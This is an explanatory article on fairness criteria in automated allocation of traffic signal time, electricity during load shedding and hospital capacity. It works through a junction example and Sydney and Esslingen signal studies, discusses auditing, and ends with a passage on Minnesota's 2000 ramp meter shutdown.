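# Fairness in automated control of traffic signals, power cuts and hospital capacity

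## How machines share out green time, electricity and beds, and what fairness can mean

Software now helps ration green time at traffic signals, electricity and hospital care. Adaptive signal control automatically adjusts the timing of traffic lights to measured traffic, dividing each cycle of a junction among the roads that meet there. In load shedding, grid operators deliberately cut supply to some customers so that the whole grid does not fail. Hospitals use forecasts and scores when they choose which patient gets a bed, a discharge team or an appointment. An allocation rule is the procedure that determines who gets the scarce resource and who waits or goes without, whether it is a hand-written formula or a learned model. A fairness criterion is a test of whether the resulting allocation is acceptable, stated precisely enough to check against data.

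### Fixed capacity

Roads, power stations and hospital wards take time to build, so capacity is fixed in the short run and serving one person delays or cuts off another. Giving the main road a longer green light keeps the side street waiting at red. On a grid, supply has to match demand at every moment. When it falls short, operators must cut power to some customers, known as load shedding, or risk what *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) describes as system collapse and cascading failures. In a hospital, a new patient can't use an occupied bed until the current patient leaves.

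The losses differ considerably. A red light delays a driver by a minute. A household in a blackout loses hours of heating or refrigeration that it can't recover, and a patient without a bed may not get treatment in time.

Operators also cannot always choose person by person. *Fairly Wired* (2025), a study of how to divide scarce electricity among households, uses a model in which the homes with power at any moment must form one connected network with the power station. In practice, a utility usually switches off whole feeders, the distribution lines that each serve a neighbourhood. Similarly, a traffic light gives everyone on one approach the same green.

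Engineers have mostly built these systems without a written view of fairness. According to *Fairly Wired*, operators usually consider only the balance of supply and demand when they cut power. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) finds fairness "largely absent" from the design logic of SCOOT and SCATS, two adaptive signal systems that together run more than 60,000 junctions. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that control engineers increasingly have to make decisive assumptions about what society wants, and mostly fall back on industry norms. Tuning a controller to minimise total delay still implies a view about whose delay matters, even if nobody wrote it down.

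### How much the software decides

Automated systems differ in how much they leave to people. Some only give advice, such as proposing a new signal timing that takes effect only if an engineer accepts it. Others make predictions that inform human decisions. A hospital's software can forecast which patients will soon be ready to leave, for example, and a manager then decides where to send staff. Other systems act without approval for each change, such as adaptive traffic signals that adjust their green times every cycle. People set the objective and limits for these signals beforehand and review the results afterwards.

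*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) uses a finer scale, with twenty types of decision-making authority. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), levels of authority usually differ in whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the human forms a view, and whether the suggestion needs an explicit instruction to take effect. A system that cuts power unless an operator objects within five minutes is different from one that waits for the operator to press a button, even if both run the same software.

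A person can be part of an automated process and still decide very little. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human who is a necessary link in each decision from one who can step into a running system without taking part in every decision, and reserves the word "oversight" for the latter. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is therefore not overseeing the system. There is evidence that people drift into this behavior. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which students on a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. So a system that officially only advises can come close to controlling decisions in practice, and the useful evidence is how often people overrule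 it.

Whether a system acts alone or only advises doesn't depend on whether it uses machine learning. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe two ways to combine a learned model with a fairness criterion. Engineers can train the model purely for accuracy and pass its predictions to a separate step that allocates the resource under an explicit criterion. Or they can include the criterion in the training objective, with a weight that sets how much it counts against accuracy. An outsider can identify the criterion fairly easily when allocation is a separate step. When the criterion is part of the training objective, the finished model reflects it only through its parameters, so an outsider needs the training code or the designer's account to identify it.

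### One junction, two plans

Suppose 100 people arrive at a junction, 90 on the main road and 10 on a side street. Under plan A, each main-road user waits 10 seconds and each side-street user waits 100. Under plan B, each main-road user waits 20 seconds and each side-street user waits 40. Here $t_i$ is the wait of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people, $\bar t$ is the average wait, and $w$ is the weight given to each second of waiting on the side street.

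| Fairness criterion | What it measures | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total waiting | $\sum_i t_i$ | 1,900 s | 2,200 s | A |
| Max-min fairness | $\max_i t_i$ | 100 s | 40 s | B |
| Gini index | $\frac{1}{2n^2\bar t}\sum_{i,j}\lvert t_i-t_j\rvert$ | 0.43 | 0.08 | B |
| Waiting cap of 60 s | is every $t_i \le 60$? | no | yes | B |
| Priority weights | $\sum_i w_i t_i$ | $900+1000w$ | $1800+400w$ | B if $w>1.5$ |
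| Equal outcomes across the two roads | $\lvert\bar t_{\text{side}}-\bar t_{\text{main}}\rvert$ | 90 s | 20 s | B |

**Least total waiting** is the default in traffic engineering. It has a real advantage, since plan B makes people wait 300 seconds longer in total than plan A, about 16% more. But a plain sum treats one person's second as interchangeable with anyone else's. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, call this a strong assumption and link it to long waits for ride-hailing cars in remote areas and to worse energy poverty. Buzna and Carvalho (2017), in *Controlling congestion on complex networks*, found in simulations that the most efficient allocation, the one with the highest total flow, left most users with no flow at all.

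**Priority weights** still add up waiting time but count some of it more heavily. With a weight of 1 on main-road seconds and $w$ on side-street seconds, plan B has the lower weighted total when $1800+400w<900+1000w$, or $w>1.5$. Hall and colleagues list grounds on which a designer might justify unequal weights, including access rights, agreed priority levels and the number of people each party represents. A bus with forty passengers is an obvious example at a junction. Changing $w$ from 1.4 to 1.6 changes which plan has the lower total, and traffic measurements can't determine which value is right.

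**Max-min fairness** means choosing the allocation whose worst-off person fares best. For waiting times, that means making the longest wait as short as possible. The idea descends from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is acceptable only to the extent that it helps the worst-off. It can impose large losses on many people for a small gain to a few. Under plan B, ten people wait 40 seconds and ninety wait 20. Max-min fairness favours a plan in which all 100 wait 39 seconds, although ten people each save only one second and the other ninety each lose nineteen. The criterion also takes no account of anyone but the very worst-off, a weakness noted in *Operational Research* (2023). A plan in which all 100 people waited 40 seconds would therefore rank equal to B. The usual remedy, called leximin, minimises the longest wait first, then the second longest, and so on, which ranks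 B above that plan.

**A waiting cap** is a fixed limit on how long anyone may wait, whatever the effect on total waiting. Operators normally combine it with another criterion, such as choosing the plan with the least total waiting among those that meet the cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, only plan B qualifies. At 120 seconds both plans qualify, and the operator chooses A because its total is lower. At 30 seconds neither qualifies, so the operator has to find a third plan, add capacity or exceed the cap. The cap is attractive because a driver can check it with a watch.

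Caps can also be relative. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, limit the ratio between the slowest and fastest journeys of travellers with the same start and destination. Their small example has two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. If drivers choose for themselves, they all pick the second road and take an hour. Sending half the traffic down each road cuts the average to 45 minutes, but half the drivers then take twice as long as the rest. On models of real road networks, Jalota and colleagues could halve this kind of unfairness for at most 2% more total travel time, compared with 16% at the invented junction. The efficiency lost to fairness depends on the network, so an operator who cites that loss as a reason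 not to act ought to have measured it.

### Why a low Gini index can mislead

The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one person has it all. It adds up the differences between all pairs of people and scales the total by the average. Plan A scores 0.43 because 900 pairs of people differ by 90 seconds. In plan B, the same pairs differ by only 20 seconds.

This index is useful as a description but dangerous as a target, because a plan that makes everyone wait two minutes scores a perfect 0. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two people bear costs of 1 and 2 under one decision and 3 each under another. The index is 1/6 for the first decision and 0 for the second, so a controller that minimised it would choose the second, which is worse for both people. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) describes the same problem in schemes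 where patients with incompatible donors swap donors. If nobody gets a kidney, the index is again 0.

One remedy is to penalise inequality without rewarding waste. Hall and colleagues give a combined score, $\bar t\,(1+\gamma G)$, where lower is better, $G$ is the Gini index and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much inequality counts. Plan A scores $19+8.1\gamma$ and plan B $22+1.8\gamma$, so B is better once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.48. The plan that makes everyone wait two minutes scores 120, far worse than either. The Gini index also depends on which units it compares. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) proposes a "grid Gini coefficient" that compares points on the network rather than individual customers. If the junction's index compared the two roads instead of the 100 people, plan B's index would rise from 0.08 to 0.17, although nobody's wait would change.

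These differences appear in simulations of realistic traffic. Riehl and colleagues simulated five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, under a reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS and under two modified versions. The version that also counted accumulated waiting on the opposing roads lowered the Gini index slightly, from 0.509 to 0.499, and the average delay from 127 to 114 seconds. The version that could end a green light early reduced the longest delay from 878 to 808 seconds but barely changed the average. The first modification is therefore better by average delay, while the second is better by max-min fairness.

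The Esslingen results comparing main and side roads are less clear than the paper's conclusion that side-road users suffer less discrimination. In one set of figures for the version that counted accumulated waiting, typical delay falls from 115 to 98 seconds on the main road and from 138 to 129 on the side roads, so the gap widens. In another set, the gap narrows from about six seconds to under two. The results come from simulations, and the longest delays varied widely from run to run.

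### What an operator can compare

Hall and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose among these criteria, which they borrow from social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking. In their view, the choice depends on what the operator can know about people's losses. If the operator can tell only who is worse off, and not by how much, max-min fairness fits. If one person's extra loss can be measured on the same scale as another's, a sum fits, with or without weights. If people's losses can't be compared at all, the remaining option is to fix a benchmark outcome and maximise the product of everyone's improvements over it, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash.

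The worked example is rooftop solar power on a line that cannot carry all of it, so the operator must cut some producers' output. Minimising the total energy lost suits laws that favour renewable generation. Making the largest single cut as small as possible suits rules on non-discriminatory access to the grid. The product rule never shuts a producer off entirely, which matters to investors. Each rule has a respectable justification, but they distribute the losses differently among producers.

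The product rule also has a weakness, because its result can change with the benchmark. At the junction, plan B has the larger product of improvements when measured against a wait of 120 seconds for everyone, but plan A narrowly wins when the benchmark is 200 seconds.

The theory usefully requires designers to state an assumption, but the assumption may still be false. Designers can easily measure seconds of delay, but not how much each second harms a person late for dialysis, so they use a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. Shilov and colleagues accept that the level of comparability can be a deliberate political decision, which seems an honest description for public services.

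### Equal treatment, unequal groups

So far the groups have been the two roads, but public argument is usually about other groups, such as racial groups or rich and poor districts. A rule can treat every individual alike and still produce a group disparity, which is a difference in outcomes between such groups.

Suppose 50 of the 100 people live in North district and 50 in South, and all ten side-street users are from South. The signal knows nothing about districts, and everyone in the same queue waits the same time. Under plan A the average wait is 10 seconds for North and 28 for South. Under plan B it is 20 and 24. The gap in averages is

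$$(s_{\text{South}}-s_{\text{North}})\times(t_{\text{side}}-t_{\text{main}}),$$

where $s$ is the share of each district's people who use the side street. That gives $0.2\times 90=18$ seconds under plan A and $0.2\times 20=4$ under plan B. It vanishes only if both districts use the side street equally or both roads wait equally long. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) states the general condition: treating similar individuals alike also yields equal group outcomes when the groups have similar distributions of the features that the rule uses.

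Equalising the averages of two groups can mean treating people in the same position differently. To equalise the districts under plan B without changing waits on the side street, South's main-road drivers would have to wait 15 seconds while North's drivers in the same queue waited 20. A traffic light can't separate drivers this way, but a clinic's booking software could give similar patients different waits. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) warns that enforcing parity between groups can seriously violate the principle that similar people get similar outcomes.

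Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness rest on compatible principles and that the conflict comes from applying their measures bluntly. His remedy is to ask where the unfairness comes from in each setting. This works well for the junction, where South fares worse because the side street waits longer. The natural repair is to shorten that wait, which doesn't require sorting drivers by address. The remedy is harder to apply when the rule depends on a feature that is itself a product of disadvantage, as when a hospital's forecast uses postcode, which also reflects income and race.

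### What an audit needs

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. Auditing a system that rations capacity therefore requires a written criterion, outcome data, access for the auditor and a consequence if the system fails the audit.

A fairness criterion must be something a system can fail, such as "no one waits more than 60 seconds", rather than a vague aim such as "the system balances the needs of all road users". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could count as complying with the official standard, yet all fell short of its goals, partly because the standard requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" matters without specifying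 what they must test.

Outcome data is a record of who waited and for how long. An average wait of 19 seconds at the junction would hide the ten people who waited 100 seconds. Checking for disparities between groups also requires information about who those people were, which a detector that counts vehicles does not collect. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that in simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and health coverage, minimising or anonymising individual records to protect privacy could sharply increase the error in estimates of group gaps.

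Disputes over audits are usually about access, since companies guard their models as trade secrets. For fairness, seeing inside the model may matter less than both sides assume. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and tested how accurately an auditor could estimate the gap between two groups. When the auditor's own model was reasonably large, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a gap measured from 0 to 1, while deeper access to the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between the classifier's average outputs for the two groups. However, the classifiers were simple, with five input features, and the result assumes that the developer answers queries honestly. When Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who swapped in the response to a different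 input, an auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance at detecting the swap.

A bad audit result also has to have consequences. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and concluded that only some audits lead to the intended accountability. Outside auditors, who have no contract with the organisation they examine, struggle to get information and risk retaliation when they publish.

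Four questions therefore apply to any signal system, power-cut plan or hospital score. What rule does it follow? Who set that rule, and with what authority? What failed once it was in use? Who besides the operator can check it?

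## Pedestrians and drivers at Sydney's adaptive signals

Sydney's traffic lights run on SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, which the state's Department of Main Roads developed in the 1970s. By 2018 SCATS connected more than 4,300 sets of signals across New South Wales, according to *Traffic Signals in Microsimulation Modelling* (2018), a since-superseded instruction from the state roads agency, Roads and Maritime Services. SCATS adjusts the lights automatically, using rules that engineers wrote by hand rather than machine learning. Engineers also enter the limits and plans within which the rules operate.

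### How SCATS times a junction

The key measurement is the degree of saturation, the share of a green light that traffic used. SCATS estimates it from detector loops at the stop line, normally one in each lane. According to the traffic signals manual from SARTSMA in South Africa, it equals the number of vehicles that crossed the loop times the average time each needs at full flow, divided by the green time available. If 15 cars cross during a 40-second green and each needs two seconds, traffic used 30 of the 40 seconds, so the degree of saturation is 0.75.

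Regional computers use these figures to set the cycle length, the time a junction takes to serve all its movements. The exact code is a trade secret, but Riehl and colleagues reconstructed the logic shared by SCATS and its British counterpart SCOOT for their Esslingen simulations. In the reconstruction, the cycle lengthens when saturation in the busiest lane exceeds 0.925 and shortens when it falls below 0.875, within a fixed minimum and maximum.

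The computers also divide the cycle into green splits, one for each phase (a group of movements that get a green light together). *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, an account from AITPM, an Australian body for traffic planners, explains that SCATS tries to equalise the degree of saturation, or how fully traffic uses its green time, on conflicting approaches. Equal saturation is a kind of fairness criterion, but it can still leave some drivers waiting longer than others. If a main road gets 80 seconds of green and a side street gets 15, both can use 90% of their green time, but drivers on the side street face a much longer red.

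Coordination depends on offsets, the delays between the start of green at one junction and the next, which let a group of vehicles get successive green lights. SCATS chooses among offset plans that engineers have written in advance, typically four per site. Neighbouring groups of signals can "marry" to run together and "divorce" when traffic changes.

Within these settings, the controller at each junction can extend a phase, end it early or skip it if no vehicle or pedestrian has called for it. The unused time goes to the "stretch" phase, which usually serves the main road. In coordinated operation, the controller can't skip the stretch phase or end it early, and the phase can last a whole cycle if there is no other demand. The main road therefore usually has an advantage even before the system calculates saturation.

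SCOOT has a similar purpose. It makes small, frequent changes to signal timings to minimise predicted congestion, according to the original report from TRL, the British transport laboratory.

### One request, however many people

Pedestrians request the Walk signal by pressing a button. Once the controller has stored that request, later arrivals normally add nothing to the record, so the controller can't distinguish one person from a crowd of forty. A larger crowd therefore can't make the signal come sooner or last longer. Vehicle detectors, by contrast, supply a count that the system uses in timing the signals. *Traffic Signal Operation* (2024), the manual of the state transport agency, Transport for NSW, allows each controller up to 48 vehicle inputs and 8 push-button inputs.

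The state agency sets the objectives. Its 2018 instruction told modellers to minimise total delay at a junction, to keep delays to minor movements in a "reasonable range" compared with major ones, and to coordinate new signals so that major flows could progress through them. These rules were for simulations, but the agency wanted simulated signals to follow its real practice. The aim is the least total waiting, with a loose limit on inequality between movements. An auditor couldn't fail a junction for exceeding that limit, because the instruction gives no number for "reasonable". At real junctions, the agency also has no routine count of pedestrians to include in the total.

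The agency's Active Transport Strategy, however, calls for more frequent and longer pedestrian phases, as WalkSydney's *Why won’t Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* (2025) points out. This policy has no effect at a junction until an engineer changes a setting.

In January 2018 the agency cut the maximum signal cycle in central Sydney from 110 to 90 seconds. Pedestrian waits fell by 18 to 40%, depending on the street, according to *Green Lights More Often* by Better Streets, a campaign group that later obtained the agency's monitoring results through an information request.

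Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If the cycle lasts $C$ seconds, the Walk signal lasts $w$ seconds and people arrive at random, the average wait for Walk is

$$\frac{(C-w)^2}{2C}.$$

With a six-second Walk signal, the minimum in the 2018 instruction, shortening the cycle from 110 seconds to 90 reduces the average pedestrian wait by about 20%, from 49 seconds to 39. At 140 seconds, the nominal cycle the same instruction recommended for new signals, the average wait would be 64 seconds.

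### Estimating a crowd from its first press

Comparing pedestrians' waits with drivers' requires an estimate of how many pedestrians there are. The transport researcher David Levinson found a way to get one from existing signal records. On a busy corner, somebody usually presses the button soon after the last Walk ends, while on a quiet one nobody may press it for a whole cycle. Levinson (2026), in *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency*, turns the time to the first press into an arrival rate:

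$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\text{number of cycles with a press}}{\text{total time spent waiting for a first press}}.$$

Suppose a controller records three 80-second periods in which pedestrians have to wait. Someone presses the button after 10 seconds in the first and after 30 in the second, and nobody presses it in the third. The time before any press adds up to $10+30+80=120$ seconds. Two presses in that time give an estimated rate of one arrival a minute, or four arrivals over the full 240 seconds. The method assumes that arrivals are random and independent of one another.

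The total delay can be calculated from the same arrival rate, $\hat\lambda$. If Walk comes $R$ seconds after the first press, the first person waits $R$ seconds. About $\hat\lambda R$ more people arrive in the meantime and wait $R/2$ seconds on average, so the total delay is $R+\hat\lambda R^2/2$.

People often arrive together, and some never press the button, so Levinson had to multiply the estimates by about 2.2 to match hand counts of 1,744 pedestrians at 11 Sydney intersections. A separate video sample of 2,003 people at three intersections gave almost the same factor. Applying the hand-count factor to the video sample overestimated the total by only 3%, but average errors for individual crossings were 22 to 24%. The method is therefore much better suited to describing a network than to resolving a complaint about one crossing.

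### Forty seconds on foot, ten in a vehicle

Levinson (2026), in *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, used this method to compare pedestrians and vehicles at 168 Sydney intersections. Pedestrians would wait an average of 39.8 seconds per crossing if everyone waited for the Walk signal, compared with 10.4 seconds per detected vehicle. Allowing for how people actually cross reduces the pedestrian average to 29.8 seconds.

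People save those ten seconds largely by walking against the signal, so 39.8 seconds better describes the delay the signal timing imposes. The lower figure also relies on behaviour observed elsewhere. Levinson (2026) reports the same two averages for 174 intersections in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories* and calls the lower one a "transferred behaviour scenario". That study covers a single day, 18 September 2018, and about 332,000 estimated crossings.

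Pedestrians probably do wait longer than vehicles on average, although the size of the gap is uncertain. Their average wait was between 2.7 and 4.8 times the average vehicle delay, depending on the calibration. Vehicles still lose more time in total, because about 14 pass for every pedestrian who crosses (Levinson 2026, *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data*). For every 39.8 seconds that pedestrians wait, vehicles are delayed by a total of about 146 seconds.

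Levinson then modelled an earlier Walk signal at 95 eligible intersections, aiming to show it within 30 seconds of the first request. The model kept the minimum length of the preceding phase, so some waits still exceeded 30 seconds. If everyone waits for Walk, the change saves 440 pedestrian-hours and adds 886 vehicle-hours.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an hour of pedestrian waiting counts against an hour for someone in a vehicle. Levinson assumed 1.2 people per vehicle, so the added delay is $886\times1.2\approx1{,}063$ person-hours. With a priority weight $w$ on pedestrian time, the change comes out ahead when

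$$440w>1{,}063,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w>2.42.$$

The change would therefore fail under equal weights. A separate seven-day experiment at 35 intersections gave a similar threshold of 2.22. With 1.5 people per vehicle instead of 1.2, the main threshold would rise to 3.02.

The results also differ widely between sites. At 29 of the 95 intersections, both pedestrians and vehicles save time, because bringing Walk forward can also bring forward the green for some vehicles. These changes are justified without giving pedestrians extra weight. At the other 66, vehicles lose time. The median there is 0.274 pedestrian-hours saved for each vehicle-hour added, which implies a break-even weight of about 4.4 at the same occupancy. If an agency first made the changes that save time for both groups, the rest would be considerably harder to justify than the overall weight of 2.42 implies.

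Unequal weights are normal in transport planning, but that doesn't settle whether 2.42 is reasonable. *Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway* (Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral, 2026) describes such multipliers as fundamental to appraising transport schemes. The multipliers for waiting come largely from public transport trips, and time in congested traffic has its own multiplier, so a planner can't simply apply the weight for waiting at a bus stop to pedestrians and leave drivers at 1. Pedestrians at the kerb are also exposed to weather, fumes and danger, which is part of the argument for giving their waiting time a higher weight.

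The experiment also holds pedestrian and vehicle numbers at their current levels, although shorter waits might encourage walking and longer ones might send drivers elsewhere. It assumes that everyone waits for Walk. People who already cross on red would gain less from an earlier signal, so the break-even weight would probably be higher if the experiment accounted for them. No one has yet tested the change on the street at these 95 intersections.

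### Limiting long waits among vehicles

The two changes that Riehl and colleagues tested at Esslingen are meant to make SCATS and SCOOT fairer among vehicles. The first adds accumulated waiting to the calculation of green time. Ordinarily, the phase with the highest saturation gains green in proportion to its lead over the others. In the modified rule, the gain is proportional to

$$\alpha\,\Delta-(1-\alpha)\,(e^{N}-1),$$

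where $\Delta$ is the lead in saturation, $N$ is the largest accumulated wait on an opposing approach and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The exponential makes a very long wait count disproportionately. However, the published formula also stops the busiest phase from losing green in this step. The waiting on the other approaches can slow or halt its growth but can't directly take time away from it.

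The second change helps a driver who has just missed a green. If a vehicle arrives near the start of the opposing phase and would have to wait longer than a set threshold, the controller ends that phase a few seconds early and gives the time to the waiting approach. It returns the time to the shortened phase in the next cycle. Each junction can do this at most once in any two consecutive cycles, which keeps the timings stable.

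The simulation reproduced an afternoon peak in March 2024 at the five Esslingen junctions, with cars, trucks, motorcycles and 11 bus lines. Each result is an average of 20 runs. For comparison, Riehl and colleagues also tested fixed timings and Max-Pressure, a method that responds to current queues.

| Criterion | SCATS/SCOOT reconstruction | With accumulated waits | With early ending | Max-Pressure | Fixed timing |
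|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 127 s | 114 s | 129 s | 145 s | 325 s |
| Longest delay | 878 s | 852 s | 808 s | 1,247 s | 2,677 s |
| Gini index of delays | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.641 |
| Total travel time | 326 h | 314 h | 331 h | 329 h | 411 h |

The ordinary adaptive system was already much fairer than fixed timing. Riehl and colleagues attribute this to the saturation measure, because a phase that already has plenty of green tends to show lower saturation and so gets less extra time.

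The additional gains from the two changes are small, and some are doubtful. The fall in the longest delay to 808 seconds isn't statistically significant. It is also inconsistent with a separate breakdown by starting road, where the longest delay with early ending exceeds 1,020 seconds for vehicles from either road. Counting accumulated waits raises average delay on both roads in the breakdown but lowers it in the table. Both sets of figures show an advantage over fixed timing and a slightly lower Gini index with either change.

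Although their stated aim is fairness, Riehl and colleagues chose the control parameters to minimise average delay, so they haven't shown how the two changes would perform if tuned for fairness. Their measures cover only vehicles, so pedestrians could wait for minutes without affecting the Gini index or the longest delay.

### Counting people in Melbourne

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal controller tested in simulations of Melbourne. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward falls as more people are delayed, including pedestrians, vehicle occupants and public transport passengers. The software divides green time between the next two phases at each junction and sets their combined length with a single decision for the whole corridor. Across seven traffic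 scenarios, it delayed significantly fewer people than the alternatives.

Here, unlike in SCATS, a learned model chooses the timings. People still chose the reward, a count of delayed people, which has two weaknesses as a fairness criterion. It treats a five-second wait and a two-minute wait alike, and it favours the larger group. At Levinson's Sydney intersections, there are 14 vehicles for every pedestrian who crosses, or about 17 people at 1.2 occupants per vehicle. Counting everyone equally is better than leaving pedestrians out, but it can still make them wait a long time.

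Simulations like these can compare rules under identical traffic, which a street trial can't do, but they can't show whether the assumed behaviour is right. The Esslingen model uses preset demand, and Riehl and colleagues list incidents, sensor failures and drivers' acceptance as topics for later research. The real SCATS code may also behave differently from a reconstruction.

In a trial at Manly, a beach suburb of Sydney, thermal cameras estimate the size of the crowd coming off ferries and buses and send the count to SCATS, which responds with longer or more frequent Walk signals. The number of people stepping out on the flashing red signal fell by 34%, according to the NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer*. The announcement gives no figure for vehicle delay. It also describes no comparison site, so it can't show how much of the fall the system caused.

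### The case for timing signals around vehicles

The simplest defence of vehicle-based timing is that most people passing through these intersections are in vehicles, so short delays to each vehicle add up. By Levinson's figures, a change that adds three seconds for each vehicle delays vehicle occupants by a combined 50 seconds or so for every pedestrian who crosses, which is more than the pedestrian's average wait.

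Buses strengthen the argument because they carry more people. If one vehicle in fifty is a bus carrying 40 people and the rest average 1.2, the overall average is almost 2 people per vehicle. The break-even weight in the 30-second experiment then rises from 2.42 to about 4, provided the delay is spread evenly across vehicles. But SCATS has a separate priority function for public transport, so an agency can protect buses without giving every car the same protection.

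Engineers also worry about effects beyond one junction. Linked signals share a cycle length, so an early Walk at one can disrupt the run of greens further along, and a growing queue can block the junction behind it. UNSW's *Pedestrians should get the green light on traffic signal prioritisation* explains that longer cycles also carry more traffic. This is partly because every change of phase uses up time while the junction clears. A loss of 12 seconds per cycle is 13% of a 90-second cycle but only 9% of a 140-second one.

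This is a good reason for long cycles on a crowded main road at rush hour. It is much weaker at night or in a shopping district, where spare capacity has little value. Shorter cycles don't always hurt drivers. InDaily's *Who waits the longest at Adelaide traffic lights?* (2025) reports an estimate that they could cut delays by 14 seconds in Adelaide and reduce most vehicle queues. The 29 Sydney intersections where both pedestrians and drivers save time are further evidence of this.

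The remaining disagreement is about priorities. In The Conversation's *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking*, Levinson argued that signal algorithms should give pedestrian time "equal or greater weight" than vehicle time. The choice between "equal" and "greater" matters because, based on his later results, equal weights wouldn't justify the 30-second target across all 95 sites. The state could reasonably weight pedestrian time more heavily in a town centre than on a trunk road, but it would need to publish the weights for anyone to check whether the signals follow them.

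Outsiders can currently check very little. Levinson released his code and outputs, but his (2026) blog post *Whose time do traffic signals save?* notes that the raw controller histories remain restricted. WalkSydney complains that timing data isn't public either. Privacy is a weak reason for withholding these records, since a button press doesn't identify anyone. In Utah, researchers working with the state transport department have built a platform for monitoring pedestrian activity from the same kind of push-button data, according to Utah State University. Releasing such data in Sydney would let residents estimate pedestrian numbers and waits at their own crossings, although Levinson's pedestrian counts for individual crossings were off by almost a quarter on average.

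## Minnesota's motorway ramp meters and the four-minute limit

Outsiders lack the records they need to check Sydney's traffic signals. Minnesota checked its ramp meters more drastically in 2000, when the legislature made the state's Department of Transportation (MnDOT) switch off the entire system and measure what happened. Ramp meters are traffic lights on motorway entry ramps that hold cars back and usually release one per green.

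### Who waits and who gains

Ramp meters have two purposes, according to *Metering Motoring*, David Levinson's history on Streets.mn. They break up groups of cars that would otherwise merge all at once, which reduces crashes. They also keep the traffic heading for a bottleneck just below its capacity, because a jammed motorway carries fewer cars per hour than a flowing one.

Metering mostly moves delay from the motorway to the ramp, so different people bear it. A driver who joined far out, perhaps before the first meter, gets a faster road for the whole trip. Someone who joins near the centre and leaves two exits later has little distance over which to make up the wait. If metering saves $s$ minutes per mile and the ramp wait is $W$ minutes, a trip gains only if it is longer than

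$$\frac{W}{s}\ \text{miles}.$$

The official evaluation later measured a saving of 2.5 minutes over about nine miles, so $s$ is roughly 0.28. At that rate, a driver makes up a 2.3-minute wait, the average at the time, after about 8 miles, and a 20-minute wait after about 72 miles. These distances are approximate because the saving varies from road to road.

When consultants reviewed other cities' practice for the Minnesota evaluation, Detroit was dealing with this by metering ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction, for reasons of equity. People living there therefore didn't have to wait at the ramp to keep rush-hour traffic from the suburbs moving.

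### The road to a shutdown

MnDOT first tested meters in 1969 and by 2000 had about 430 of them, covering about 210 miles of motorway around Minneapolis and St Paul. By the late 1990s some drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes. Levinson writes that the engineers judged the system by speed and flow on the motorway and didn't see ramp delay as an important measure. The chief ramp-meter engineer told a newspaper that he would encourage drivers with no faster alternative to "change jobs or change houses".

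In 1999 Dick Day, a state senator from a rural town outside the metered area, campaigned to turn the meters off. A House bill that year, summarised in Williams's *Study of highway ramp meters* (1999), would have set them all to flashing yellow for a month. MnDOT commissioned three university studies that relied on simulations and existing data, but in May 2000 the legislature insisted on a real shutdown, which the engineers thought would be "catastrophic".

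The legislature left MnDOT in charge of commissioning the study, which cost $651,600. MnDOT set up an advisory committee and a technical committee to protect its credibility, and both helped choose the consultants. According to Levinson, the process excluded many of MnDOT's ramp-meter engineers, as well as the university researchers MnDOT had funded. He was close to the dispute, so his description of the engineers' attitudes isn't neutral.

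### Five weeks on, five weeks off

Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* compares five weeks when the meters were on, starting 11 September 2000, with five weeks when they were off, starting 16 October. MnDOT announced the shutdown date only a week ahead, to give drivers time to plan but little time to change their habits beforehand. It kept its cameras and incident detection running throughout.

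The consultants measured traffic on four corridors chosen to represent the region's different types of motorway. They drove instrumented cars along each corridor at the typical speed of traffic. At each ramp they studied, they posted at least two observers to record when vehicles joined and left the queue. They also held focus groups and conducted about 1,500 telephone interviews, half before the shutdown and half during it.

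| Measure at peak times | Change with the meters off |
|---|---|
| Traffic volume on the motorway | down 9% |
| Motorway travel time | up 22% (2.5 minutes over nine miles) |
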